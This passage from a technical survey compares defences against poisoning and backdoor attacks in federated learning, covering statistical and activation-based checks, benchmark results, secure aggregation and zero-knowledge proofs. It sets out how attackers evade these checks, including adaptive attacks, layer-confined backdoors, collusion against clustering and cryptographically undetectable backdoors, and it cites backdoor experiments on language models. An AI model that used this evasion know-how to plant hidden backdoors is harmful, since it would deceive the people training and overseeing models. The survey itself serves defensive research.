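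A small example shows how. Suppose a layer receives the numbers $(1, 0, 0)$ for one clean picture, $(0, 1, 0)$ for another and $(1, 1, 0.5)$ for a rare one. Adding 2 to the weight on the third number raises the layer's output by 1 on the rare picture and has no effect on the clean ones. If the rare picture's third number were 0.01, the same effect would require a change 50 times as large. In general, the required change $\Delta$ satisfies

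$$\|\Delta\| \le \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{m}}{\rho}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the adversarial change to the input, $m$ is the number of rare inputs, and $\rho$ is close to zero when the layer receives nearly redundant numbers for different inputs. Rare inputs help the attacker because they tend to be less redundant.

The theorem assumes a fully connected network with limited weights. It also requires the layer's inputs for all the clean and rare examples to be linearly independent, so a layer that receives 512 numbers can meet this requirement for at most 512 examples. This is unrealistic for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images but quite realistic for probe data, since FLARE and FeRA use far fewer than 512 images. In a network of this kind, an attacker who knew the probes could plant a backdoor that left every activation on them unchanged. But the theorem does not consider other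 clients' updates, so a server that compared updates might still detect the change to the weights.

*Attack of the Tails* also proves that checking a finished model for backdoors is NP-hard, even for a defender who can look up the correct answer to any input. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can decide for every ReLU network (a common type) whether it ever gives a wrong answer. This result concerns the worst case and counts any single wrong answer as a backdoor. A server that compares updates has an easier task because it only needs to find one of them suspicious.

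According to another proposition, if inputs are spread uniformly, a network can be built to misbehave only in a region so small that gradient-based search will almost certainly miss it. For example, the backdoor could respond only to pictures whose average brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above 0.75. A uniformly random picture with the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has a chance below $10^{-166}$ of being that bright. (The paper's proof sketch prints a threshold of 0.5, which half of all such pictures exceed, but the argument works with any higher fixed value.) For all other pictures, the backdoor has no effect and its gradient is zero, so the gradient can't guide a search towards it. This result again applies to a finished model and a contrived distribution of inputs.

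Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove stronger results for a company that trains a complete model on a customer's behalf. If the customer can only query the model, the company can add an undetectable backdoor whatever the training procedure. The proof assumes, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The backdoored model checks whether part of each input is a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, and changes its answer if it is. Without the key, even someone who can read the whole model cannot efficiently find an input that triggers the backdoor, so no efficient choice of probe data would expose it through the model's answers. But the backdoor is not designed to hide the signature check from someone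 who reads the parameters, and the units that perform the check might well have unusual activations on ordinary inputs.

When customers can read every parameter, the proofs cover only two simple kinds of network. Both have a single hidden layer with random weights, and training adjusts only the layer after it. The company tampers only with the random numbers. To tell its network from a clean one, a customer would have to solve certain problems about lattices or graphs that cryptographers and computer scientists believe are intractable.

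A malicious client in federated learning has much less power than this company, because the server chooses the starting weights and a client that replaced the random layer would be changing parameters that honest clients leave alone. Neither result covers a server that can compare every client's update. Both are more relevant when the server itself plants the backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues also think that backdoors planted through poisoned data are probably detectable, citing Spectral Signature. In later tests by Qi and colleagues, that method removed only 10% to 13% of the adaptive attacks' poisoned images. This weakens the argument, but passing four detectors doesn't show that the attacks would pass every efficient one.

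Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on what attackers can hide if they can influence training only through labels. Such an attacker can plant a backdoor only if the training procedure learns from examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the same rule for recognizing triggers. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot plant it through labels.

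Results from four language models were consistent with this. When the rule depended on one secret position in a list of 16 numbers, the backdoored models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing.

The proof concerns reconstructing a backdoor rather than detecting one. It assumes that the defender has examples of triggered inputs, which a federated server usually lacks. Kaneko found that an existing search method could supply usable examples for fairly simple triggers, such as a set of up to eight phrases that must all appear in a text. The proof also excludes attackers who write the parameters directly, as any malicious client can.

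### What stricter checks cost honest clients

If the server can't distinguish an attacker's rare data from an honest client's, a stricter check will reject more of both. Wang and colleagues showed this by dividing the Southwest planes between one attacker and ten honest clients. Krum never selected an update from any of these clients. Multi-Krum occasionally accepted updates from the honest ones, but only when several of them took part in the same round.

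In a related test, one honest client had 588 correctly labelled pictures of planes from another airline, WOW. Krum kept the backdoor out but also rejected this client, so the shared model was poor at recognising WOW planes. Without a defence, the model learned both the WOW planes and the backdoor.

A low overall false positive rate can conceal this harm. Suppose 1,000 clients include ten attackers and 20 honest clients with the same kind of rare picture. If a check rejects 90% of both groups and nobody else, it rejects nine attackers and 18 honest clients. Its false positive rate is only 18/990, or 1.8%, but it has excluded nearly all the honest clients whose updates could have trained the model on those pictures.

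The figures for centralised detectors are exact, but they count images rather than clients. On unpoisoned data, Spectral Signature discarded 15.0% of the images and SPECTRE 1.5%, while the other two discarded none. For federated defences, the harm to honest training often has to be inferred from accuracy. In Herath and colleagues' traffic-sign test, FilterFL lowered accuracy from 96.8% to 78.9% when all clients were honest, though it barely lowered accuracy on hair colour. In the SPA experiments on CIFAR-100, BackdoorIndicator kept the success rate of the four attacks without optimised triggers below 0.3%, but ordinary accuracy was 2 to 11 percentage points lower than with no defence.

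Rejecting honest clients can also help an attacker directly, because each malicious update that gets through then has more weight in the average. Neves describes a case with FreqFed, a defence that breaks updates down into frequencies and then clusters them. During a 300-round attack with enlarged updates, FreqFed rejected every malicious update in all but one round. In that round, it accepted all three malicious updates and rejected all seven honest ones, which was enough for the backdoor that labels dogs as trucks to reach 89.4%.

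### How much hiding weakens an attack

Defenders can reply that an undetected attack may still fail, because satisfying several checks at once may leave the backdoor too weak to matter. Whether it does depends on what the checks measure. Suppose the ideal backdoor update has length 1, and a check forces the attacker to remove the part of it that lies in some direction. If the cosine between the update and that direction is 0.6, a length of 0.8 remains. A second check with the same cosine, in a direction at right angles to the first, reduces the length to $\sqrt{1 - 0.36 - 0.36} \approx 0.53$. But if each cosine is only 0.1, ten checks in mutually perpendicular directions still leave a length of 0.95, so adding checks that are almost unrelated to the backdoor weakens it very little.

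Qi and colleagues measured the trade-off for their blended trigger by varying how many triggered images had correct labels:

| Triggered images with correct labels | Attack success rate without a defence | Poison removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% |
| 200 | 74.1% | 0% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0% |

Hiding the poison lowered the attack's success rate here, but the attack could still succeed about three-quarters of the time while evading SPECTRE completely. With the patch trigger, the success rate fell much less, to 97.5%, and none of the poison was removed.

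The federated results are similarly mixed. Herath and colleagues found that SABLE became less effective when they forced its parameters to stay very close to the shared model's. DeepSight held MIGO's dogs-as-trucks backdoor to 71.6%, and most of that disappeared after the attack ended, because honest clients kept training on correctly labelled dogs. The backdoor with the Southwest planes peaked at 98% or more under every defence, and 600 rounds after the attack it was still above 73%. The reply is therefore best supported for backdoors that honest data contradicts, and least supported for rare-data backdoors, which are also the hardest to tell from honest updates.

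The adaptive tests of FLARE and of FLAME's complete defence also favour the defenders, because the backdoor failed in both. MIGO does not refute the reply, because Neves adjusted the attack to one defence at a time and never required it to pass all ten together. Lyu and colleagues ran a closer test, an adaptive attack against GeminiGuard, their defence that combines checks on parameters and activations.

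## Both kinds of check under the same attacks

Most of the tests so far compared a new defence with a few older ones, under attacks that the new defence's designers chose. Lyu and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison of statistical and learned checks. They ran GeminiGuard and nine earlier defences against the same five backdoor attacks, with evenly distributed data and with five kinds of uneven data. They used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and the server picked ten clients at random each round.

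The five attacks differ mainly in their triggers and in how they try to last:

- BadNets uses a fixed, visible mark.
- DBA splits the mark between the malicious clients.
- The edge-case attack mislabels rare natural inputs, as in *Attack of the Tails*.
- Neurotoxin concentrates on parameters that honest updates seldom change, so later training is less likely to erase the backdoor.
- IBA uses a barely visible pattern that the attacker optimises.

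### FLAME against FLARE

FLAME, the best-known statistical defence in the comparison, clusters updates by direction, then clips them and adds noise. FLARE compares hidden activations on probe images and is the only one of the nine defences that relies on activations alone. The table shows attack success rates against both on CIFAR-10, with averages across all five attacks.

| How clients' data differed | FLAME, Neurotoxin | FLARE, Neurotoxin | FLAME, average | FLARE, average |
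|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 7.3% | 10.7% | 5.6% | 7.9% |
| Random class proportions (Dirichlet) | 15.7% | 34.3% | 16.3% | 18.0% |
| One main class each | 9.0% | 14.1% | 8.8% | 12.7% |
| Two classes each | 52.1% | 8.1% | 25.7% | 9.7% |
| Amount of image noise | 9.4% | 9.9% | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| Amount of data | 22.8% | 17.3% | 21.0% | 18.3% |

Whether FLAME or FLARE defended better against Neurotoxin depended on how the data was split among clients. When each client had only two classes, the backdoor worked more than six times as often under FLAME as under FLARE. With a Dirichlet split, which draws each client's class proportions at random, it worked about twice as often under FLARE as under FLAME.

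FLAME's failure when each client holds two classes may be due to differences between the clients' data. Ten classes make 45 possible pairs, so few of the ten clients in a round hold the same two, and their updates point in many directions. FLAME's majority cluster may then include poisoned updates that look typical and leave out honest ones, as it did in Foroughi and colleagues' tests. Comparing activations on a common set of images may be less sensitive to these differences.

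If that explanation were right, FLARE should also do better under the Dirichlet split, but it did much worse there against Neurotoxin. FLARE had a lower attack success rate than FLAME in all five tests with two classes, but in only two of the five with Dirichlet data and none with one main class. Its average across all the tests was lower than FLAME's, at 12.7% against 14.7%, but without the two-class tests it would have been higher, at 13.3% against 12.5%. These results suggest that each check fails in conditions where the other may work. They don't show that learned checks cope better with uneven data in general.

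*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, a 2026 review, also recommends different checks for different data. Against backdoors, it prefers checks on a client's consistency over time, such as FLDetector, when data is even. It advises more cautious filtering when data is uneven, and possibly a trusted validation set when it is very uneven. In Lyu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the attacks' average success rate under FLDetector was 5.1% with even data and 41.5% when clients held very different amounts of data. A server can't easily follow such advice, though, because it doesn't see the clients' data and may not know how it is uneven.

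### Problems with relying on one table

Lyu and colleagues report one number per combination and don't report how much it would vary between training runs. The edge-case attack's success rate against FLARE was 9.8% with even data and 3.7% with two classes per client, although the second setting should be harder to defend. Random variation could explain a difference of that size. The study also used one network for each dataset. Three of its researchers had developed FLARE, so they were probably better able to make it work than to tune the competing defences.

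Many of the paper's success rates on CIFAR-10 are constant multiples of its rates on Fashion-MNIST. Of FLARE's 25 success rates on uneven CIFAR-10 data, 19 equal 1.3 times the Fashion-MNIST rate for the same attack and data split, to within rounding. For FLDetector, 14 of the 25 equal 1.25 times the Fashion-MNIST rate. FLAME's 52.1% is also 1.25 times its Fashion-MNIST rate of 41.66%. Different networks trained on different pictures should not produce constant ratios, and the paper does not explain them.

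The reversal on CIFAR-10 depends on FLARE's 34.3% under the Dirichlet split, which is one of the six exceptions to its usual ratio. If it had followed the ratio, it would have been 10.6%, lower than FLAME's 15.7%, and the reversal would have disappeared. The Fashion-MNIST figures show the same reversal for Neurotoxin, with FLAME ahead under the Dirichlet split and far behind with two classes, but the ratios make it hard to treat the two datasets as separate confirmations. Someone else would have to repeat the experiment before anyone chose a defence based on these figures.

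### GeminiGuard's two stages

Lyu and colleagues argue that checks on parameters and checks on activations miss different attacks, so GeminiGuard applies both:

1. The server adds each update to the shared model and computes the cosine similarity and the Euclidean distance between every pair of resulting models.
2. It clusters the models, using all their parameters together with each model's total similarity and total distance to the others. It discards any model that is too far from every cluster's centre.
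3. It runs probe inputs through the remaining models and computes FLARE's measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, between each pair, using several layers instead of one.
4. It averages the remaining updates, giving more weight to clients whose activations are close to the others'.

If $\bar d_i$ is client $i$'s average discrepancy from the other clients, its weight is

$$S_i = \frac{e^{1/(T\bar d_i)}}{\sum_k e^{1/(T\bar d_k)}}$$

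where the setting $T$ determines how sharply the weights differ. Suppose two of ten clients are malicious and all ten pass the clustering. Let the discrepancy be 1 between honest clients, 2 between an honest and a malicious client, and 0 between the two malicious ones. The average is then 1.22 for an honest client and 1.78 for a malicious one. With $T = 1$, the two malicious clients still have 16% of the total weight, hardly less than the 20% they would get from plain averaging. With $T = 0.1$, they have 2%. Lyu and colleagues don't state which value they used.

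Colluding clients could exploit both stages. The clustering discards only models that are far from every centre, so malicious models that closely resemble one another could form their own cluster and pass. The weights depend on average discrepancies, so they lack the protection against collusion that FLARE gets from counting neighbours.

In the experiments, GeminiGuard nevertheless did far better than the other nine defences. Attack success rates against it ranged from 0% to 1.0% on CIFAR-10, and the highest on any dataset was 1.1%, for a model that classified tweets as positive or negative. Three untargeted attacks lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most 1.6 percentage points.

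The backdoor figures are lower than one would expect even from an unattacked model. Without an attack, the CIFAR-10 models were right about 65% of the time on uneven data. If their mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 3.9% of the pictures from other classes would be classified as the attacker's class. GeminiGuard's average was 0.35%. Some classes attract fewer mistakes than others, which could explain part of the gap, but a tenfold difference is surprising.

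### What the ablations leave out

An ablation removes part of a system to find out how much that part contributes. Lyu and colleagues varied the quantities used for clustering and the number of layers compared, using the IBA attack on CIFAR-10:

| Version of GeminiGuard | Even data | Two classes per client |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering on parameters only | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Clustering on cosine similarity only | 1.0% | 3.0% |
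| Clustering on Euclidean distance only | 1.6% | 5.0% |
| Activations from one layer | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Activations from two layers | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Activations from three layers | 0.5% | 0.8% |

Every version kept both stages, so the results don't test the paper's main claim that the combination is better than either stage alone. A comparison with FLARE gives some indirect evidence. Both FLARE and the one-layer version of GeminiGuard compare activations in the next-to-last layer, but with two classes per client the attack succeeded 15.0% of the time under FLARE and 2.2% under GeminiGuard. The clustering may account for much of the difference, although the two defences also calculate their weights differently.

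The differences between versions are also small relative to the variation between runs. On even data, the paper reports success rates of 0.98% and 0.10% in two places for what appears to be the same defence, attack and dataset. Replacing the CIFAR-10 probe images with CIFAR-100 images raised the rates only slightly, from 0.1–0.6% to 0.25–0.91%.

### The adaptive test

Lyu and colleagues then designed an attack to evade both stages. The malicious client trained its backdoored model with one penalty for distance from the average honest update and another for distance between its hidden activations and the honest average. The researchers searched for the best balance between these penalties, the backdoor and ordinary accuracy. The attack succeeded often without a defence and much less often with GeminiGuard, across several datasets and all five kinds of uneven data. The paper shows these results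 only in a chart.

This is a better test than most defences get, because the attack has to pass both checks at once. But the attack is designed only to stay close to the honest average, not to exploit the rules for clustering and weighting. Colluding clients could use the two weaknesses described above. A patient attacker could also make many small changes, as MIGO did to get past CrowdGuard.

It's also unclear how well the attacker knew the average it was trying to match. The paper's stated assumptions don't let the attacker see other clients' models, and an estimate from its own data would be poor when every client has different classes. If the attacker had to rely on such an estimate, the uneven data made the test easier for GeminiGuard. The test is therefore moderately good evidence that GeminiGuard works against attackers that imitate typical clients, but weak evidence that it works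 against attackers that know its design in detail.

### Independent benchmarks

FLPoison, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, covers 2,040 combinations of attacks, defences, datasets, training methods and data splits. It provides little evidence about learned checks because it doesn't include FLARE or CrowdGuard. The closest defence it includes to a learned check is DeepSight, which examines models' outputs on random inputs as well as their last layers.

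Average success rates for the targeted attacks, most of them backdoors, were as follows:

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| FLTrust | 18.8% | 46.3% |
| FLAME | 22.2% | 17.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| DeepSight | 35.7% | failed to run |

DeepSight failed on CIFAR-10 because its settings did not suit the experiments. It also took about 1.7 million times as long as plain averaging, although plain averaging takes almost no time. FLAME did well on both datasets, and Zhang and colleagues rank it the best overall defence against these attacks. Multi-Krum's low rate on CIFAR-10 is surprising given how badly it did against the small shift, but most attacks in this group were not designed to stay close to the honest updates.

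Under untargeted attacks, FLTrust was the only defence whose accuracy averaged about 80% on uneven data. In this test, the server had examples distributed like the clients' data, as FLTrust requires. When Zhang and colleagues raised the share of malicious clients from 10% to 48% on MNIST, average accuracy under the untargeted attacks fell by about 35% for Krum, 20% for FLAME and 1% for FLTrust and DnC.

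A second benchmark contradicts the good results for FLAME. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, trained a CIFAR-10 model for 2,000 rounds without attackers, then let 10% of the clients turn malicious. With a fixed mark as the trigger, the backdoor worked 58.2% of the time under plain averaging and 84.2% under FLAME. FLAME caught 11.5% of the malicious updates, and only 4.1% of the updates it rejected were malicious. At those rates, in a round with one malicious client among ten, FLAME would reject about 2.7 of the nine honest updates on average and usually keep the poisoned one. The attacker's share of the average would then rise from 10% to about 12%, which seems too little to explain the whole increase in the backdoor's success.

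The timing of the attack may explain some of the disagreement. When a model is nearly trained, honest updates mainly reflect the peculiarities of each client's data, so they differ more from one another and a poisoned update stands out less. FLPoison also had every client take part in every round, whereas Dao and colleagues sampled ten of 100. FLAME's results differ more between these studies than FLAME's and FLARE's averages differ in Lyu and colleagues' table.

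Which defence detects best also depends on the dataset. These are the shares of malicious updates that three defences caught when the trigger was a fixed mark:

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 11.5% | 69.4% |
| DeepSight | 10.4% | 93.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.0% | 26.3% |

Multi-Krum had an advantage because Dao and colleagues supplied it with the number of malicious updates in each round. In rounds without attackers that number was zero, so it removed nothing and had a false positive rate of 0%. In the same rounds, FLAME rejected 39.3% of honest updates, DeepSight 25.6% and BackdoorIndicator 99.1%. BackdoorIndicator's high detection rates on CIFAR-10, which reached 100% for one attack, are worth little when it rejects nearly all honest updates in rounds without attackers.

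IBA's optimised trigger worked 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 under all six detection methods. But Dao and colleagues found that such triggers could fool the model on up to 60% of test images before the attacker had sent any poisoned updates, so a check on updates can't reduce that part of the success rate.

The benchmark also uncovered faults in published code. The code for one attack included a version of DeepSight that miscalculated the distances between clusters, which made it much worse at detecting the attack. Anyone who relied on that code would have underestimated DeepSight.

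Dao and colleagues describe FLARE but leave it out of their results because they assume that the server has no clean data. The best outside test of FLARE is in a paper about attacks, *POLAR* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025). *POLAR* tested FLARE on unevenly distributed CIFAR-10 images with fewer than 10% of clients malicious. The ordinary BadNets attack succeeded 5.8% of the time on average with ResNet-18, but 45.8% with VGG-19. Changing the network therefore made a larger difference than most of the data splits did in Lyu and colleagues' tests.

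Attacks confined to a few layers did much better. An existing attack of this kind averaged 59.9% against FLARE with ResNet-18, and Yu and colleagues' own version averaged 73.6%. This is likely because changing few parameters also keeps the activations on clean images closer to normal. FLARE checks only the next-to-last layer's activations, but a change to any earlier layer can affect those, so avoiding that layer would not be enough to evade the check. Foroughi and colleagues had found that such attacks pass FLAME and FLTrust, so these attacks currently defeat the best-known checks of both kinds.

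Comparisons from 2026 have not yet settled whether statistical or learned checks work better. *BackDFL* (2026) extends benchmarking to networks without a central server, where each client must judge the updates it receives from others. One of the defences it tests accepts more updates in early rounds, when uneven data makes honest clients' updates differ, and becomes stricter later. Phan and colleagues compare learned checks mainly with one another, on network traffic. They say that an earlier method, Fed-LSAE, makes activations more comparable on uneven data by compressing them, and that it needs no probe data on the server.

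### How defence papers choose their tests

The disagreements between benchmarks suggest that the choice of experiment can decide whether a defence looks good. Khan and colleagues examined how 50 papers on defences made this choice:

- Around 30% relied solely on MNIST.
- About half gave clients identically distributed data.
- About 40% used simple attacks, such as random noise or reversed signs.
- About 40% trained with single gradients, which takes longer and gives an attacker more rounds to do damage.
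- Only 24% tested settings with very many clients, such as phones.
- Only 4% reported how well the model worked for individual clients.

MNIST is a poor test of defences because attacks do little damage to models trained on it, so even a weak defence can look effective. Khan and colleagues ran the same untargeted attack on several datasets, with 20% of clients malicious and the trimmed mean as the only defence. Accuracy fell by less than 1% on MNIST and by up to 50% on CIFAR-10.

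Training speed had a similar effect. In an earlier study, clients sent a single gradient in each of 2,000 rounds, and this attack reduced accuracy on MNIST from 96% to 81%. Khan and colleagues let clients train for longer before sending each update. Accuracy then reached 98% in 50 rounds and the attack had little effect, so most of the apparent robustness came from the training method.

These habits leave different gaps in the testing of each kind of check. Simple attacks and evenly distributed data make statistical checks look better than they are, because the poisoned updates are easy to separate by length or distance. Designers of learned checks have tested them on more difficult data, but fewer outsiders have tried to break them. Few of the 50 papers looked at individual clients, so harm to honest clients with unusual data would have gone unnoticed in nearly all of them.

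### Results by type of attack and check

In the table below, "caught" means that the attack succeeded less than 20% of the time or, if it was untargeted, that the model kept most of its accuracy. For Lyu and colleagues' backdoor tests, the success rate is the average over their six CIFAR-10 data splits. Entries that depend only on their figures deserve less confidence. "Untested" means that none of the studies named in the table reports a separate result for the combination. Where studies or defences disagree, the cell gives both results.

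| Attack | Length | Direction | Other updates or own past | Compressed update | Hidden activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted poisoning | Missed by clipping (Xie and colleagues) | Caught by FLTrust (Cao and colleagues); missed by FLAME (Zhao and colleagues) | Missed by Krum (Baruch and colleagues) | Caught by FLGuard (Lee and colleagues) | Caught by FLARE (Wang, Xiao and colleagues) |
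| Scaled backdoor, sent in one round | Caught by clipping (Dao and colleagues) | Missed by FoolsGold (Dao and colleagues) | Caught by the trimmed mean, missed by Krum on CIFAR-10 (Dao and colleagues) | Untested | Untested |
| Backdoor with a fixed mark, sent repeatedly | Missed by clipping (Dao and colleagues) | Caught by FLAME (Lyu and colleagues); missed by FLAME (Dao and colleagues) | Caught by Krum, missed by FLDetector (Dao and colleagues) | Missed by FLGuard (Lyu and colleagues) | Caught by FLARE with ResNet-18, missed with VGG-19 (Yu and colleagues) |
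| Backdoor confined to a few layers | Untested | Missed by FLAME (Foroughi and colleagues) | Missed by Multi-Krum (Foroughi and colleagues) | Untested | Missed by FLARE (Yu and colleagues) |
| Backdoor on rare natural inputs | Missed by clipping (*Attack of the Tails*) | Caught by FLAME (Lyu and colleagues); missed by FLAME (Neves) | Missed by Multi-Krum (Neves) | Caught by FLGuard (Lyu and colleagues) | Caught by FLARE (Lyu and colleagues); missed by CrowdGuard (Neves) |
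| Backdoor with an optimised trigger (IBA) | Missed by clipping (Dao and colleagues) | Caught by FLAME (Lyu and colleagues); missed by FLAME (Dao and colleagues) | Missed by Krum (Dao and colleagues) | Caught by FLGuard (Lyu and colleagues) | Caught by FLARE (Lyu and colleagues) |
| Attack designed for the particular check | Missed by clipping (Fenaux and colleagues) | Caught by FLAME (Nguyen and colleagues) | Missed by FLDetector (Khan and colleagues) | Caught by FLGuard (Lee and colleagues) | Caught by FLARE (Wang, Xiao and colleagues) |

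## What a check can see in real deployments

Every check described so far examines each client's update separately, or the model that the update produces. Systems that protect clients' privacy may hide both from the server. In very large systems a client may send only one update, and some methods of training language models do not produce whole updates.

### Updates that the server cannot read

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) cites attacks that reconstruct clients' private examples from the gradients they send. Secure aggregation prevents this by hiding each update with random numbers, called masks, that cancel when the updates are summed.

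Suppose three clients want to send 3, 3 and −3 for some parameter, and arithmetic wraps round at 100, as hours on a clock do at 12. The clients add masks of 41, −15 and −26, which sum to zero, and send 44, 88 and 71. These sum to 203, which wraps round to 3, the correct total. The server learns nothing from any one number alone, because a random mask makes every value from 0 to 99 equally likely.

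The server therefore cannot compute the length of any client's update, its cosine similarity to other updates or its distance from them, so even the extreme $(-57, 4)$ from the toy example would go unnoticed. It also can't run probe data through a client's model. It can still test the new shared model, but if it found a backdoor there, it would not know which client was responsible. As *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) points out, secure aggregation protects only confidentiality, so it does not stop a client from submitting a poisoned update.

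### Proving that a hidden update is short

RoFL restores the length check. Each client attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that a statement about hidden numbers is true without revealing the numbers:

1. The client sends a commitment to each entry of its update. This works like a sealed envelope: the server can't read the entry, and the client can't change it later.
2. The client proves that every entry lies within an allowed range.
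3. To prove a limit on Euclidean length, the client also commits to the square of each entry, then proves that the squares are correct and that their sum is small enough.
4. The server verifies the proofs and discards the update of any client whose proof fails.

The range proof is necessary even when the server only checks the update's length, because the arithmetic wraps round. If numbers wrap round to 0 at 100, an entry of 10 adds 0 to the squared length instead of 100, which makes the update look shorter than it is.

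The proofs require a lot of computation and data. For an update of 8,192 numbers, a client took 5.5 seconds to produce the proof and the server took 0.57 seconds to verify it, both on a cloud machine with 16 virtual processors. The hidden update and its proof took up about 1.6 megabytes, compared with 33 kilobytes for the same numbers in ordinary 32-bit format. Three alternative designs took between 3.5 minutes and 4.7 hours to produce the proof. Proving time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so at RoFL's rate, a client training ResNet-18, which has 11 million parameters, would need about two hours per round to produce its proof.

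Lycklama and colleagues reduce the work of checking. If the server limits only the size of each entry, it can check a random sample that it picks after the client has committed to its update. When 1% of the entries break the limit, a sample of 1,000 misses all of them about once in 23,000 attempts, but when only one entry breaks the limit, a sample of a tenth of the entries misses it 90% of the time. Sampling does not work for a limit on Euclidean length, because one unchecked entry could wrap round and hide an update of any size. For that limit, the clients train a compressed model with fewer parameters. The models in the paper's full tests had between 19,000 and 818,000 parameters.

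The server also has to choose a threshold without seeing the lengths of the updates. In RoFL, clients can report their own lengths, and the server can set the threshold at 1.5 times the median. Clients don't have to prove that their reports are true, because a minority of false reports cannot move the median outside the range of the honest reports.

In Lycklama and colleagues' experiments with this threshold, one malicious client took part in every round, alongside 29 or 39 honest ones. The success rate stayed below 10% for backdoors that relabelled ordinary 7s or green cars. For backdoors on rare inputs, such as European-style 7s or Southwest planes, it reached 50% after 75 rounds for the digits and 500 for the planes. Adding an artificial mark to the ordinary inputs raised the success rate by more than 85 percentage points for digits and 25 for CIFAR-10. These results support the explanation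 suggested earlier, that clipping stopped Sun and colleagues' backdoor but not Fenaux and colleagues' because honest clients could correct a backdoor only if they had examples of the inputs it affected.

### Cosines and clusters on split updates

Checks that compare clients with each other need more than a proof from each client. *DP2Guard* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses two servers that must not share what they receive. A client splits its update into two random-looking parts and sends one to each server. For example, it could split the honest update $(3, 4)$ into $(50, -20)$ and $(-47, 24)$.

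Each server averages the parts it received and subtracts that average from each part. The first server then sends its results to the second, which adds the matching parts together. The random numbers cancel, so the second server obtains $u_i - \bar{u}$, the difference between each client's update and the average update.

In the toy example, the average is $(2.4, 4)$. The second server gets $(0.6, 0)$ for each of the nine honest clients and $(-5.4, 0)$ for the attacker. Subtracting the average removes what all the clients have in common, so the cosine similarity between an honest client's update and the attacker's drops from 0.28 to −1.

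The second server then scores each client on its squared deviation in the direction of greatest disagreement, as in DnC, and on its median cosine similarity to the others. It divides the clients into two clusters and discards the smaller one only if the clusters are far enough apart, which should reduce the number of honest clients it rejects when nobody is attacking. Each client's weight in the average also depends on a trust score, 70% of which comes from earlier rounds.

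Han and colleagues tested label flipping and three untargeted attacks, but no backdoors. When 40% of the 50 clients were malicious and the CIFAR-10 data was unevenly distributed, the most damaging attack left accuracy at 64.5% under DP2Guard, 60.7% under FLTrust, 58.5% under DnC and 10% under plain averaging. Some of the results look odd. On evenly distributed Fashion-MNIST data, FLTrust had exactly the same accuracy under two attacks at all four shares of malicious clients, and ShieldFL, another defence, also had four matching pairs.

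DP2Guard is cheap because the servers do ordinary arithmetic on the split updates, and clients only have to generate random numbers and upload twice as much data. But its privacy protection seems to have a serious gap. If $U$ is the final weighted average and $w_i$ are the clients' weights, which add up to 1, then

$$\bar{u} = U - \sum_i w_i\,(u_i - \bar{u})$$

The second server has every term on the right-hand side. It calculated the differences and the weights itself, and DP2Guard publishes $U$. The server can therefore calculate $\bar{u}$ and add it back to each difference, which reveals every client's update. This contradicts Han and colleagues' theorem that neither server alone learns anything about the individual updates. Lycklama and colleagues also doubt that separate, non-colluding servers are easy to arrange in practice.

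Clients may also want assurance that the server filters updates honestly. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, the server publishes a proof that it correctly calculated the cosine similarities, applied its threshold and weighted the accepted updates. The proof does not reveal how many updates the server rejected, so attackers get less feedback about the threshold. The server presumably has to read the updates to produce the proof, so the scheme hides them from the public but not the server.

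### Why learned checks are harder to run on hidden updates

DP2Guard can subtract averages on the two parts separately because the results add up correctly. This does not work for neural networks, because many use the function $\max(0, x)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If two servers hold 50 and −47 as parts of the number 3, applying the function separately gives 50 and 0, which add up to 50 instead of 3.

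The servers would need a more elaborate protocol to get the right answer for every such step. Lycklama and colleagues consider the overhead of general-purpose secure computation prohibitive even for robust aggregation rules, which are much simpler than a neural network. A learned check also involves more arithmetic. Computing an update's length takes one multiplication per parameter, as does running one probe input through a fully connected network, so FeRA's 64 probes would take 64 times as many multiplications. A convolutional network needs even more because it uses each parameter at many positions in the image.

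A linear encoder is an exception, because encoding the two parts and adding the codes gives the code of the whole update. Two servers could therefore run such a check with little more overhead than DP2Guard. But linear encoders also have the large blind spot described earlier.

A client could instead run its model on the probe data itself and prove that the activations are normal. But a malicious client that knew the probes could more easily make a backdoor that the check doesn't detect. The server could reveal the probes only after clients had committed to their updates, as RoFL does with its random samples, but it would need new probes for every round.

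CrowdGuard avoids this overhead by comparing the unencrypted models inside secure hardware. Clients have to trust the hardware, but for a small group of hospitals this currently seems more practical than running a neural network on encrypted updates.

### Phones that appear once

Khan and colleagues ran one test at a scale closer to that of a phone deployment. The clients were 342,477 users of the programming site Stack Overflow, and the model learned to predict words in their posts. The server picked 50 users in each of 1,500 rounds, for a total of 75,000 selections, or 0.22 per user. With random selection, about 80% of users would never take part and about 2% would take part more than once.

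Checks that rely on a client's history, such as FLDetector and FoolsGold, are of little use when clients don't return regularly. Even when they do, keeping their histories can take a lot of storage. Khan and colleagues, whose method repairs models after they have been poisoned, needed about 200 gigabytes to save every client's updates from one long training run on MNIST.

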